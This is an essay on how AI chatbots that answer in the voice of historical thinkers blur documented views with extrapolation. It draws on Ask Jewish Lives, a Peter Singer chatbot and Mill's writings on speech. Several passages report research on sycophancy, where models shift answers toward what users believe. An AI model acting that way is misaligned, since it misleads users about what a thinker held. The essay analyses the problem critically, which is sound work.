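# Separating a thinker's documented record from speculative extrapolation in AI answers

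## What AI systems are asked to do when they speak for a thinker

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions in the voice of a historical person. Museums, schools and app makers already use them this way, and anyone with a general chatbot can do the same by asking what John Stuart Mill would think of social media or what Marx would say about automation. Sometimes the person did discuss the subject, and the answer can report what they said. Often they did not, because the subject did not exist or had not taken its present form. The answer then has to go beyond the person's documented record, but it can look the same as one that reports what they said.

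Ask Jewish Lives, a free website that opened in June 2026, is a useful example because its makers were careful about sources. It grew out of Jewish Lives, an 86-volume series of biographies from Yale University Press, according to Peter Ephross in *Ask Jewish Lives Lets You Talk to Historical Jewish Figures*. Visitors choose one of nine figures: Albert Einstein, Sigmund Freud, Emma Goldman, Baruch Spinoza, Theodor Herzl, Henrietta Szold, Louis Brandeis, the Talmudic sage Akiva or the prophet Elijah. The chatbot replies in the first person, with footnotes. Rebecca Keys, who manages the series, told the Jewish news agency JTA that the answers draw only on the biographies and that guardrails keep the chatbot from making things up.

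JTA's reporter asked the chatbot where Szold, who founded the women's organization Hadassah, and Einstein stood between a Jewish nation-state and a homeland shared with the Palestinians. "Szold" favored a single land in which Jews and Arabs would live together. "Einstein" said that, for him, being a nation had never required having a nation-state. "Brandeis", the Supreme Court justice who also led the Zionist Organization of America, hoped for a majority-Jewish democracy with equal rights for its Arab minority. The footnotes led to Francine Klagsbrun's biography of Szold and Steven Gimbel's of Einstein, and the Brandeis answer drew on Jeffrey Rosen's. These answers had a good deal of support, because all three people took public positions on Zionism and their biographers worked through the evidence. The chatbot also kept the three positions distinct.

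The reporter then asked the chatbot's "Akiva" whether AI tools would tempt serious researchers to cut corners. Akiva lived in the first and second centuries and is known through what later rabbinic texts report. The chatbot gave a short sermon on the sanctity of intellectual labor, saying that a machine that can write and calculate is only a vessel, and that people should not "confuse the vessel with the spring." No ancient source addresses artificial intelligence. A biography can supply at most Akiva's reported attitude to study, so the application to machines has to come from somewhere else. The chatbot keeps the same voice when it moves from that attitude to machines.

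A harder case lies between these two. In *AI-stein*, the journalist Emily Tamkin asked a chatbot speaking as Einstein, who died in 1955, what he thinks of Israel today. The answer expressed the fear that Jews had endangered their own spiritual and ethical survival if they had chosen narrow nationalism and force. Its footnote led to a real passage in which Einstein warned against chauvinism and saw no irreconcilable differences between Jews and Arabs in Palestine. Tamkin noted that Einstein had not told her this, though the answer had some basis. The gap is obvious when Akiva is asked about AI, but Israel today sounds like the same subject Einstein addressed, so a reader could easily mistake a verdict on the present for something he held.

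Even where the biography covers the subject, readers can't tell from a first-person answer whose view they are getting. JTA noted that the first-person lines are often paraphrases of the books. Asked about the scholar Louis Ginzberg, who became engaged to another woman in 1908, "Szold" explained that her renewal began once she stopped blaming herself and recognized how he had used her labor. Szold may have written something like that, Klagsbrun may have concluded it about her, or the chatbot may have turned a looser remark by either woman into a confession.

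The chatbot can decline to answer. When Ephross asked who would win the 2026 World Series, "Einstein" replied that the question suited a fortune teller better than a physicist. But hardly anyone would have taken Einstein for an authority on baseball. The chatbot did answer about Israel, a subject on which readers might well defer to him.

Other designers have refused to build AI that speaks for a thinker. eJewishPhilanthropy's *As AI spreads, Jewish groups grapple with what it means* describes a "Maimonides bot" that used the twelfth-century philosopher's writings to answer questions about matters such as stem cells. Michael Kellman of Sefaria, a free digital library of Jewish texts, said that his organization wanted to stay far away from that approach. According to The Jewish Chronicle's *The AI librarian that can help with our Jewish learning*, the assistant that Sefaria launched in August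 2026 works more like a librarian, finding sources without ruling on questions of religious law. Readers have to draw their own conclusions from the texts. First-person bots are unlikely to go away, because Sefaria's assistant doesn't answer the questions that people bring to a Maimonides bot.

### How a language model produces such an answer

Developers first train a language model to predict text. In this stage, called pre-training, they give it an enormous collection of writing and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it becomes good at guessing the next word or piece of a word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, describes pre-training on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. A model trained this way learns a great deal about Einstein. The material likely includes his own essays, but also encyclopedia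 entries, misattributed quotations and internet arguments about what he would think now. All of these adjust the same weights, and training does not store Einstein's own sentences separately from those misattributed to him.

Developers then tune the model to be a useful assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on chosen examples, typically questions paired with good replies. In preference tuning, the best-known form of which is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. These preferences reflect many good qualities, such as clarity, but they are a poor measure of fidelity to a dead thinker, because people comparing two "Szold" replies can rarely check either against her letters.

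The footnotes depend on a further component, usually a retrieval system, though Keys has described only the limit on the site's sources and not how the site works. In a retrieval system, software splits the books into passages, finds the ones that best match the user's question, and gives them to the model along with the question and an instruction such as "answer as Henrietta Szold". The model can then draw on those passages when it writes its reply.

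Retrieval changes the material given to the model but not its weights. Ephross calls Ask Jewish Lives a closed loop, which may be an accurate description of its library, but the Akiva answer also drew on material from outside that library. A biography of a second-century rabbi is not a source for the sermon's reference to machines that write and calculate, so that reference came from the reporter's question or from the model's training.

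### Projection, presentism and sycophancy

Projection means attributing to a thinker a view that comes from the user, the model or the present day. A projected view may still be correct. Rabbinic texts compare scholars to cisterns and springs, so the imagery in the Akiva answer may come from that tradition. But the opinion that machines store knowledge without being a source of it is common in current writing about AI. If the answer took its verdict from that writing, it gave the reporter a 2020s opinion in rabbinic imagery, whatever Akiva himself might have thought.

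A question can introduce presentism, the reading of the past through present concepts and values, before the model begins its answer. JTA's reporter offered a scale from nation-state to shared homeland, which comes from a current argument about an existing country. Brandeis died in 1941 and Szold in 1945, before the State of Israel existed. An answer that places them on the scale accepts the terms of the current argument.

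The model can add presentism of its own. *TimeCapsule* (2026) argues that current models easily copy nineteenth-century diction while keeping modern scientific, political and ethical frameworks, and calls this a structural form of presentism. Its remedy is a model trained from scratch only on British texts from 1800 to 1875, so that later ideas are missing.

The training texts are literature, parliamentary records and periodicals.

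*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well ordinary models can answer as someone from the past, such as an American fashion writer of the 1870s. Its 866 questions are built from 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. On tasks that called for writing a passage, the best model scored 71.7, up from 26 for a 2024 model, on a scale that puts the average genuine period answer at 90. The newest models imitate period style very well. When they are asked to write something from 1884, a classifier trained on period prose usually dates the result to within four years. They are still recognizable because they exaggerate, filling dialogue with misplaced thees and thous and making women too pious. This exaggeration is also a form of presentism, since it builds the past out of whatever differs most from today.

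The same tests give some reason to doubt the drastic remedy of training a model only on old text. Talkie-1930, which was trained that way, scored 32.9 at best on the writing tasks, but it is also a small model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training material from that of size. None of these scores transfers directly to Einstein, because Underwood and colleagues tested types of writer rather than named thinkers and deliberately left out famous authors. A model has far more of Einstein's words to go on, which should help with subjects he discussed but much less with those he never encountered.

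Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer toward what the user seems to believe or want. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as affirming the user's stance even when that goes against the facts or sound judgment, and notes that other researchers also count cases where the model matches the user's stance without making a factual error. The wider definition matters more here, because on a question the thinker never faced, there is usually no recorded fact for the answer to contradict.

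Suppose two people ask an AI speaking as Einstein about Israel today. One says she thinks Zionism was a mistake, and the other mentions a son in the Israeli army. If the AI sounds disappointed to the first and protective to the second, the difference came from the users, because Einstein's record is the same for both. Each reply could still cite a real source, since Einstein resisted the idea of a Jewish state with borders and an army but considered himself a Zionist, as Tamkin learned from another of the site's notes.

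Recent evidence suggests that preference tuning, the usual explanation for sycophancy, is only part of the cause. In the usual account, people favor replies that match their premises, so the training signal comes to reward agreement for its own sake, and further training strengthens the habit. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three small open models through each stage of their training. One of their tests describes a user's background and opinions on politics, philosophy or language technology and asks which of two positions the model supports. After pre-training alone, the models sided with the user about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Across all three of their tests, the models' sycophancy scores after supervised fine-tuning were already at least 92% of their scores after preference tuning. *From Preference Data to Personalization*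 (2026) found, consistent with this, that the pressure to agree in preference data is uneven and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. A developer who fixed only preference tuning would probably still have a simulated Einstein that leans toward the user's views.

Giving the model a specific persona may not do much to keep users from swaying it either. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave five models the personas of American political types and then added a user's identity or opinion on a policy question. The persona changed the model's starting position but had limited effect on how far the user then shifted it. None of the personas was a historical figure. One with an extensive written record might hold its position better, but this study provides no evidence that it would.

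### The four requirements and the two questions about them

One proposed safeguard requires any answer that speaks for a thinker to cite passages, label inferences, give rival readings and state uncertainty. Citations should stop a model from inventing views, because readers can look up the cited words. Labels mark whether a sentence reports the documented record, interprets it or extrapolates from it, so that readers don't mistake a conclusion for the thinker's own statement. Rival readings keep an answer about Einstein from presenting one scholar's interpretation, or the one the user prefers, as settled when it is disputed. A statement of uncertainty should keep a guess about his views on artificial intelligence from sounding as confident as a quotation from him about Zionism.

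Ask Jewish Lives partly achieves the first of these with its footnotes, but its format makes the rest harder. A character who speaks as Szold cannot easily say that historians disagree about what she meant, or that her last sentence paraphrased Klagsbrun, without breaking character. An answer based on a single biography also reflects that biographer's interpretation, however good it is.

The requirements may have two effects, and each needs its own evidence. They may reduce how much of an answer comes from the user, the model or the present day. A researcher could test part of this by having users with opposite opinions put the same question to "Einstein", with and without the requirements, and measuring how much the replies differ. The requirements may also help people who see the citations, labels, rival readings and doubts get better at distinguishing what Einstein held from what the chatbot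 supplied. Experiments on trust are relevant to this second effect, but they have to allow for the possibility that readers simply believe an answer more when it has footnotes.

The safeguard depends on readers doing what Tamkin did. She opened the footnote, read the passage about Jews and Arabs in Palestine, and saw that it did not contain the verdict on Israel today. A reader who notices the footnote but does not open it gets the same answer, and the footnote seems to give him more reason to believe it.

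## Documented views, interpretations and extrapolations

Tamkin found the gap between Einstein's words and the chatbot's verdict by reading the passage cited in the footnote. Such gaps vary in size, so it helps to sort claims about a thinker into four grades by how far they go beyond the documented record. The table illustrates the grades with the question of whether John Stuart Mill (1806–1873), the English philosopher who wrote *On Liberty*, would have wanted governments to make online platforms remove false political claims.

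| Grade | What it asserts | An example | What could show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented view | The thinker said this | Mill wrote in 1859 that silencing an opinion robs the human race | The text itself |
| Interpretation | The thinker meant this | By "opinion" Mill did not mean a plain statement of fact | His other writings, and the debates he was joining |
| Near extrapolation | His stated principles imply this for a case he could have recognised | He would have opposed a law making newspapers withdraw criticism of the government | The same evidence, or a lost letter about such a law |
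| Far extrapolation | He would say this about a new kind of case | He would oppose a law making platforms remove false political claims | No document, only argument about what carries over |

Near and far extrapolations are both phrased with "would", but a document could confirm a near one. In *The Historiography of Philosophy*, the American philosopher Richard Rorty (1984) imagined historians agreeing on what John Locke would have said to Thomas Hobbes if Hobbes had lived a few decades longer. Someone might then discover a manuscript in which Locke imagined that conversation. Mill could not have written about recommendation algorithms, so no manuscript could confirm a claim about what he would have said about them.

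The difference between them is still a matter of degree. Mill knew newspapers, mobs, libel courts and governments that prosecuted publishers, so he could have answered a question about any of these without learning new facts. Somebody would have to explain platforms to him before he could answer a question about them, and the explanation would affect his answer.

### Mill on false opinions and false facts

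Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), denied that a people has any right to silence an opinion, whether directly or through its government. If everyone but one person agreed, he argued, they would have no more right to silence the dissenter than the dissenter would have to silence them. Suppressing a true opinion takes away people's chance to give up an error. Even if we could be sure that an opinion was false, he wrote, "stifling it would be an evil still," because people would lose the livelier sense of the truth that comes from seeing it challenged.

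People cite the corn-dealer passage in the third chapter of *On Liberty* for Mill's limits on speech. Mill wrote that the opinion that corn-dealers starve the poor should go unmolested "when simply circulated through the press", but that the same opinion may justly incur punishment when someone delivers it to an excited mob outside a corn-dealer's house or hands it round the mob on a placard. He did not say whether the charge against corn-dealers was true, and his reasoning does not depend on it. He was also discussing whether to punish the person who stirs up the mob, not whether to make a printer withdraw a text. An AI answer that cited the passage to show that Mill accepted limits on misinformation would be quoting him accurately, but the passage is about incitement and does not support that claim.

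A passage at the end of the second chapter comes much closer to the question. Mill was answering people who would permit free expression only within the bounds of fair discussion. He agreed that unfair argument can deserve severe censure, and he counted suppressing facts, misstating the elements of a case and misrepresenting the opposite opinion among its gravest forms. But he wrote that people do all this in good faith so often that it can rarely be called morally culpable on adequate grounds, and "still less could law presume to interfere with this kind of controversial misconduct." This documented view concerns something very like political misinformation, but it doesn't quite settle the question. Mill's reason is that misrepresentation is so often honest, which may not apply to a campaign that knowingly invents a fact.

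Thirty-four years earlier, when he was eighteen, Mill had distinguished false opinions from false statements of fact in an unsigned article on the law of libel, which appears in Mill and Taylor's *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XXI* (1984). He argued that society must tolerate false opinions for the sake of true ones, because nobody can draw a line between them. But he saw "no corresponding reason for permitting the publication of false statements of fact." He thought that the truth of an alleged fact depends on evidence, and that the people who decide on evidence in other cases can safely decide it.

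Niesen (2019), in *Speech, truth and liberty*, argues that Mill still held this view in 1859. On this reading, *On Liberty* gives new reasons for protecting false opinions but leaves the old distinction unchanged, so a government could restrict false statements of fact without contradicting the book. Niesen acknowledges that most interpreters disagree. Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* lecture notes offer some support, finding that Mill says little about publishing facts. *Truth, discussion and free speech in On Liberty II* likewise concludes that the second chapter does not defend free speech in today's broad sense.

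There is also evidence against Niesen's reading. Mill includes the suppression of facts in his list of misconduct that the law should leave alone. He says the press may circulate the opinion that corn-dealers starve the poor, which sounds a lot like a factual accusation. Niesen also reports that in 1865 Mill thought the law should protect even someone who states that two and two make ten, though Niesen doubts that the argument of *On Liberty* supports this. Niesen's reading is a serious one, but an AI answer that gave it as Mill's view would be presenting an interpretation as a documented view.

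Near extrapolation is fairly safe for questions about opinions. Mill could easily have understood a law that made newspapers withdraw criticism of the government whenever a magistrate judged it mistaken, and his arguments of 1825 and 1859 both count against it. It is harder to extrapolate his view of a law that made newspapers withdraw a false report of a candidate's death. In 1825 he would probably have let a court order the withdrawal. By 1859 he might still have agreed to that, or he might have replied that the law has no business correcting political argument.

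Platforms make the question harder. The state would be giving orders to a company, the company would probably use software to find the posts, and a social media feed has something in common with both the press and the mob. A lot then depends on why Mill treated the mob differently from the press. Niesen notes that some leading interpreters take him to be limiting speech that causes harm, in which case a law would focus on the likely effects of a post. Niesen thinks Mill was concerned with situations in which people can't deliberate, in which case it would focus on how the feed works. These readings of Mill's sentence about a corn-dealer could therefore lead to different laws for platforms, but both would require assumptions that Mill never supplied.

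The record therefore strongly supports the claim that Mill would have opposed removing false political opinions, at least from anything he would have recognised as the press. It gives much weaker support to any claim about false statements of fact. "False political claims" covers both, so a flat yes or no to the original question would claim more than the texts support.

Scholars extrapolate too, and their wording doesn't always show it. German law forbids people to deny, endorse or trivialise Nazi crimes. Niesen thinks that Mill "may well side with" the German constitutional court on denial, because denial is a false statement of fact. But he writes, in the plain present tense, that Mill "parts company with the Court" on endorsement and trivialisation. Mill died sixty years before the Nazis took power, so both claims are extrapolations. The Pomona lecturer makes it clearer that he is extrapolating.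 After arguing that society can stop people from publishing instructions for nuclear weapons, he adds, "I would be surprised if Mill did not agree."

### Hard cases at the boundaries

Socrates left no writings, so every documented view of his is somebody else's report. Mill relied on such reports when he described Socrates as a man "handed down to us by those who best knew both him and the age" and referred readers to Plato's *Apology* for the accuser's charge of atheism. An AI answer can document only that Plato or Xenophon wrote that Socrates said something. Plato also made Socrates the main speaker of dialogues he wrote long after Socrates died, and scholars disagree about where Socrates's views end and Plato's begin. The claim "Socrates believed in the Forms" therefore depends on an interpretation of why Plato gave him those lines, even though it looks like a documented view.

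An answer can quote a thinker accurately and still misrepresent them if they changed their mind. The historian Quentin Skinner (1969), in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*, gave the example of Locke, whose earliest political works defended a markedly authoritarian position. Simply calling Locke a liberal describes, at best, views he held in his fifties and would have rejected in his thirties. Mill also became less confident in open debate. In 1825 he wrote that "truth never fails, in the long run, to prevail over error." By 1859 he admitted that even the freest discussion often makes sectarian opinions worse, and he expected it to benefit mainly calmer bystanders. Anyone asking about misinformation would want to know when Mill wrote the passage an answer quotes, but software that searches his collected works for the best match to a question may not take the date into account.

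A writer may also state views he does not endorse. Mill liked to put his opponents' case as strongly as he could, and in the second chapter of *On Liberty* he gives a long paragraph to an imagined critic. When governments are sure that a doctrine is dangerous, this critic says, "it is not conscientiousness but cowardice to shrink from acting on their opinions." Mill's reply starts in the next paragraph. If a retrieval system found only the critic's paragraph, it would give the model a word-for-word quotation in favour of suppressing false and pernicious opinions, and a reader who checked the quotation would find it in Mill's book.

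Irony is harder to catch because the clue may lie in another book, so a chatbot limited to one thinker's own works could cite them perfectly and still miss it. Skinner warned that classic texts may contain a good many jokes that contemporaries would have recognised at once, and he suspected Plato and Hobbes of making them. He later told Lévy and Tricoire (2007), in the interview *Quentin Skinner*, how he came to see Machiavelli's *The Prince* as partly a satire. He read every book called *De principe* or *Il Principe* printed in Italy up to Machiavelli's death, and he noticed how often Machiavelli asserted the opposite of what Cicero had taught. Cicero thought it better for a leader to be loved than feared, and Machiavelli answered that it is safer to be feared. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books similarly argued that a reader who took every sentence of *The Decline and Fall* at face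 value would badly misjudge Edward Gibbon's religious beliefs.

Private letters can be franker than published work, but the writer usually has one recipient and one purpose in mind. In 1854 Mill declined an invitation to join the council of the Neophyte Writers' Society, partly because its members would publish conflicting opinions. He explained, "I am not desirous of aiding the diffusion of opinions contrary to my own." Stefan Collini quotes the letter in his introduction to Mill and Taylor, where he warns readers not to let Mill's defence of toleration hide how partisan he was. The letter is consistent with *On Liberty*, because declining to help spread an opinion is different from silencing it. It might have some bearing on whether a platform's owner may refuse to promote views he dislikes, but it has very little on whether a government may force him to delete them.

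### Which Mill the question is about

"What would Mill think?" can refer to several versions of Mill. One is Mill as he was in 1859, who would not have understood a question about online platforms. Another is a Mill who has been told about the present, and his answer would depend partly on what he heard. He might react differently if he first learned about governments that order platforms to delete criticism than if he first learned about a false rumor that spread on the eve of an election.

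A user might also mean Mill after years of reflection and argument. This version is hard to dismiss by Mill's own standards, because he held that people earn the right to trust their judgment by listening to everything others can say against it, and he expected future ages to reject many opinions common in his own. But the longer the imagined reflection lasts, the less his actual opinions constrain the result. Finally, the user may want to know what the principles in Mill's books imply, whether or not he would have accepted the conclusion.

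A thinker's documented views, interpretations of them and extrapolations from them are easy to confuse when the thinker is dead. A chatbot built to represent a living philosopher has shown how they can differ. Sankalpa Ghose made it with Peter Singer, the Australian utilitarian best known for his work on animal ethics, mainly from Singer's own writings. In *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?*, Häyry describes interviewing the chatbot and then asking Singer what he thought of its answers. The interview was about whether scientists should stop using *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm a millimetre long, in research if it meets some criteria for sentience.

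At first the chatbot defended the research, arguing that the harm to the worms was negligible and the possible benefits were huge. Häyry then suggested that scientists who cannot rule out sentience should take precautions and stop exposing the worms to smells they try to avoid. The chatbot's answers gradually became more favorable to the idea, but Singer was not persuaded. He pointed out that flatulence in public is legal and asked why bad smells should be banned for roundworms.

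Häyry wonders whether the chatbot might be right in one sense, because Singer's published work may support more precaution than Singer himself is willing to accept. Häyry notes that Singer, too, is interpreting what he wrote years ago, so he may not have the last word on it. I think who is right depends on what the user wanted to know.

Singer's own statement settles the matter if the user wanted his opinion. But if the user wanted to know what his principles imply, Singer can still be mistaken, even though he is unusually well informed about them, and the chatbot's conclusion needs the same support from the texts as his.

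However, the interview is weak evidence that Singer's own views differ from his books. The chatbot moved toward precaution only after Häyry pressed it. Ghose explains in *Is that what I think like?* that he designed the persona to be friendly at all times, and both Häyry and Singer noticed that it avoided confrontation. Its extra concern for the worms may have been sycophancy toward Häyry rather than something drawn from Singer's publications.

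Ghose calls the chatbot a portrait, and Singer has been able to correct it. Singer judged an earlier version's answers accurate but its style not direct enough, and he objected to the word "delves", which he never uses. Ghose promised to change both. Singer later told Häyry that the chatbot got nothing really wrong. Mill is dead, so he cannot correct a chatbot that speaks as him, even if its maker is equally careful.

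### What Skinner, Rorty and Williams would allow

Skinner's 1969 essay is the classic argument against crediting writers with views they could not have held. Skinner criticized the belief, as he worded it in a revised version, that the great theorists were all commenting on a fixed set of fundamental concepts. Historians who believe this look for each writer's contribution to each topic, and they find one whether or not the writer meant to make it.

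Skinner gives the example of Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century political writer who made some remarks, derived from Aristotle, on the executive role of a ruler and the legislative role of the people. Modern commentators connected these remarks with the separation of powers, a doctrine about protecting political freedom, and argued over whether Marsilius had founded it. According to Skinner, the doctrine goes back to a theory about the fall of the Roman Republic that appeared some two centuries after Marsilius died, and Marsilius was not discussing political freedom at all. Skinner called the debate meaningless and criticised even the scholars who denied Marsilius the credit because they could not find the doctrine in his text. In Skinner's view, they should have objected that Marsilius could not have meant to join a debate whose terms did not yet exist.

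Skinner drew a test from such cases. A historian's account of what a person meant or did fails if that person could never "be brought to accept" it as accurate. "Mill argued that governments should not decide which opinions people may hear" passes. "Mill opposed content moderation" fails if it describes what he was doing in 1859, since he had no such concept. The test does not strictly apply to "Mill would have opposed content moderation", which is a claim about what he would have thought, not what he meant or did. But Skinner was also critical of that kind of claim. He argued that "we must learn to do our own thinking for ourselves" because the classic texts deal with their own questions and not ours.

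An AI answer that followed Skinner would set out what Mill wrote and whom he was arguing with, without giving a verdict on platforms. Mill opened his second chapter by hoping that nobody needed to defend the press against tyrannical government any longer, and he worried more about the intolerance of the public. A user who asked about state regulation might still learn from the answer that Mill had a different danger in mind. Skinner told Lévy and Tricoire that much of the point of studying the past is that historians can recover ways of thinking that later generations lost, and people can then ask whether those have any value now.

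Critics have questioned whether anyone can recover a writer's intentions as cleanly as Skinner's method seems to require. Keane (1988), in *More Theses on the Philosophy of History*, argues that interpreters can't step outside their own time and language, so they always help determine the meaning they find. He also thinks Skinner exaggerates how well authors understand the significance of their own words, an objection that would count against treating Singer as the final authority on his books. Lamb, in *Quentin Skinner's Revised Historical Contextualism*, contends that Skinner's arguments fail to support his method and have flaws much like those he found in others. The debate continues in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas and Beyond* (Blau), a collection that ends with a rejoinder from Skinner.

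Keane makes a good point, and Skinner had conceded part of it in 1969, when he wrote that readers always bring expectations to a text. But it does not justify the commentators' readings of Marsilius, because readers who cannot escape their own concepts can still find out that a concept arose after the book was written.

Rorty accepted Skinner's test for historical reconstruction, which describes dead thinkers in terms they would have accepted. He also defended rational reconstruction, which doesn't apply that test. It treats dead thinkers as colleagues and puts their arguments into present-day terms so that philosophers can argue with them. Rorty thought philosophers should do both, but separately. Rational reconstruction is anachronistic, and he found nothing wrong with that as long as those who do it know that it is. In the same way, historians of science say without embarrassment that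 Aristotle had a false model of the heavens, and people say that Columbus discovered America although he thought he had reached Asia.

Rorty distinguished between two Aristotles. Skinner's test concerns the man who walked the streets of Athens, but philosophers also want to know what an ideally reasonable and educated Aristotle could come to accept. Rorty similarly imagined Locke finding out what he had really meant only after talking with Jefferson, Marx and Rawls in heaven. This uses a looseness in Skinner's wording, because what someone can "be brought to accept" depends on how much he learns first.

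Rorty expected historians to agree, at least ideally, on what a dead thinker would have told his contemporaries, but he did not expect philosophers of different schools to agree about Plato, because each school would re-educate him differently before arguing with him. An AI answer that followed Rorty could therefore have Mill support a removal law, provided it listed what this Mill had learned since his death in 1873 and included the caveat that a differently educated Mill might oppose the law. The "Akiva" answer from Ask Jewish Lives had neither the list nor the caveat. It discussed machines that write but didn't explain who had told Akiva about them.

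Rorty also doubted that anyone can finish the historical work before starting the philosophical work. He thought readers can't get far in working out what dead thinkers meant until they have some idea of how much those thinkers got right. If so, readers always run some risk of projecting their own views onto a thinker. For example, someone who thinks it obvious that governments may restrict factual lies will find it easier to believe that Mill thought so too.

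The English philosopher Bernard Williams drew a related distinction between the history of ideas and the history of philosophy in the preface to his 1978 book on Descartes. He described the history of ideas as history first and philosophy second, concerned above all with what a work meant in its own time. In his account, the history of philosophy gives priority to philosophy and relates a thinker's ideas to present problems. Williams placed his own book nearer the history of philosophy and called it a rational reconstruction in an openly contemporary style.

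Williams's distinction affects what an AI answer has to prove. An answer in the history of ideas needs evidence about 1859. One in the history of philosophy could apply Mill's argument about fallibility to officials who decide which posts are false, and conclude that a removal law would be a mistake. It would then have to defend that conclusion with reasons, including reasons to think the argument works for facts as well as opinions. Mill would deserve credit for the argument, but citing him would not be evidence that the conclusion was true or that he would have drawn it.

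## Why quoted passages cannot settle what a thinker would say about a new question

An AI answer can quote and cite Mill accurately and still be wrong about what he would have said, and checking the quotation will not reveal the mistake. A passage about one case supports a conclusion about another only if the two cases are alike in the ways that mattered to the writer. The assumption that they are is called a bridge premise, and it is not in the record.

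### One passage and two verdicts

In *On Liberty*, Mill protects the accusation that corn-dealers starve the poor when it appears in the press, but not when it is made to an excited mob outside a corn-dealer's house. This passage is a fair test because it is easy to invent a similar modern case. Suppose food prices have jumped, and a woman writes in a neighborhood social media group with 5,000 members that the owner of the local supermarket is starving the poor. The passage doesn't settle whether Mill would have let the government punish her.

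One answer treats her post like a newspaper article, which her neighbors read alone at home and can think over, or check against the price of wheat, before they do anything. If so, Mill would have left her alone. Another answer treats the group as Mill's mob, since its members are already angry, can see one another getting angrier, and are ten minutes' walk from the supermarket. In that case he would have allowed the punishment. Both answers could cite the same passage and quote it accurately.

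Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. The thinker left no verdict on the new case.
2. A passage about an older case supports a verdict on the new one only together with a bridge premise about what carries over.
3. The record does not contain that bridge premise.
4. Someone who checks a citation learns whether the passage exists and whether the answer reports it correctly.
5. So checking the citation leaves the bridge premise unchecked.

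The claim that the record does not contain the bridge premise is the most open to attack. It is partly true by definition, because if Mill had written that an angry crowd is a mob wherever its members are, the reader would need no bridge premise and the answer would be an interpretation. But the record can also bear on a bridge premise without containing it, as it does here. Mill allowed punishment for handing the accusation round the mob on a placard, so he cannot have thought that writing is safe in itself. Anyone who argues that he would have protected the post because the woman wrote it down has misread him. The record still leaves open whether 5,000 people in their own kitchens can be a mob.

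The crowd Mill imagined was angry, close to the house and gathered in one place, so he had little reason to say which of these made the speech dangerous. A social media group can be angry and close by without gathering anywhere. New technology often separates features that used to occur together, and the writer of an old text usually didn't say which of them mattered.

The same thing happens in real AI answers. *Nudge*, by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, recommends arranging people's choices so that they tend to choose well, for example by enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out. Sunstein's *AI As A Time Machine* includes a review of the book that the AI model Claude wrote in the manner of Mill. The review opens with a notice that it is pastiche, and Sunstein thought it even better than a companion piece in the manner of Friedrich Hayek. The review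 is good, and its simulated Mill worries that defaults work by bypassing people's judgment. He says that people who merely defer are like an ape that can imitate. The comparison draws on a real passage in *On Liberty*, where Mill wrote that someone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs only the ape's faculty of imitation.

The simulated Mill then comes down in favor of pension defaults anyway. He reasons that a worker who never got round to the form had made no judgment for the default to displace. The whole verdict depends on this claim, and the review cites no passage for it. He also says that his principle "was framed against the open exercise of coercive power", which a default is not. The real Mill applied the principle more widely, to the moral coercion of public opinion as well as to legal penalties. This doesn't prove that he would have opposed pension defaults, because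 a default isn't public opinion either. But somebody could start from the same line about the ape, add the premise that people learn to choose only by having to, and write an equally Millian review that rejects the defaults.

### How far a passage can move the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a more exact version of the argument. Suppose a reader is 60% confident that Mill would have left the woman alone, and then reads the corn-dealer passage. What matters is how likely Mill was to write that passage if he was the kind of thinker who would have left her alone, and how likely if he was the kind who would have punished her. Suppose it is 0.9 either way, since both kinds of thinker could happily have written it. Then the reader's new confidence is

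(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.54 / 0.90 = 60%.

The passage is authentic and on the right subject, and it has changed nothing. Now suppose a letter turned up in which Mill defended a printer who had sold an angry newspaper to the crowd during a bread riot. A Mill who would have punished the woman could have written that letter, but it would be surprising. If its likelihood is 0.9 on one hypothesis and 0.3 on the other, the sum becomes

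(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.54 / 0.66 = about 82%.

These numbers are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones, but the formula still shows that the ratio between the two likelihoods is what matters in a citation. A passage helps when it is more likely under one verdict than the other. Retrieval systems typically choose passages that resemble the question, which does not ensure that those passages favor either verdict. The corn-dealer passage resembles the woman's case more closely than almost anything else Mill wrote, and the ratio is still about one.

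Quotations in an AI answer pose a further problem because the model selects them. Mill's collected works run to 33 volumes, and a model that searches them for support after reaching a verdict will usually find some. Suppose it would produce a quotation that seems supportive 95% of the time when its verdict was right and 90% of the time when it was wrong. Seeing the quotation should then raise the reader's confidence in the verdict from 60% to about 61%. That figure would be higher if the answer also had to report passages against its verdict.

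The formula also shows that a citation can be strong evidence when the passage is almost impossible to reconcile with a verdict. Suppose a user is 60% confident that Mill would have let a minister close a newspaper for arguing that bread costs too much. Mill's statements against silencing opinion are very likely if he would have opposed the closure, say 0.9, and very unlikely if he would have supported it, say 0.01. The user's confidence should drop below 2%. This is a serious objection to any claim that quotations are useless for new questions, and the argument has to accept that passages can rule verdicts out. A reader with the text can also catch an answer that contradicts what the thinker plainly wrote.

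But ruling out one verdict usually leaves several others. Mill might have favored fining the woman but not jailing her, punishing her only if a riot followed, or leaving her alone and making the platform delay posts while tempers were high. All of these are consistent with the passages that rule out ministerial censorship.

Several passages together can also fail to settle the question if they all need the same bridge premise, as passages by one author on one theme often do. Three independent passages, each three times as likely if Mill would have left the woman alone than if he would not, would take the reader from 60% to almost 98%. Historians rightly reason this way all the time. But suppose all three passages are about newspapers, and they bear on the woman's case only if a neighborhood group counts as a kind of press. A reader who gives that premise a 50% chance should end up halfway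 between 98% and 60%, at about 79%. Three hundred more passages about newspapers could not take the figure past 80%, because none of them is evidence about whether the group is like the press. Passages that need different bridge premises, such as remarks about crowds, courts and rumor, would be stronger evidence if they all pointed the same way for unrelated reasons.

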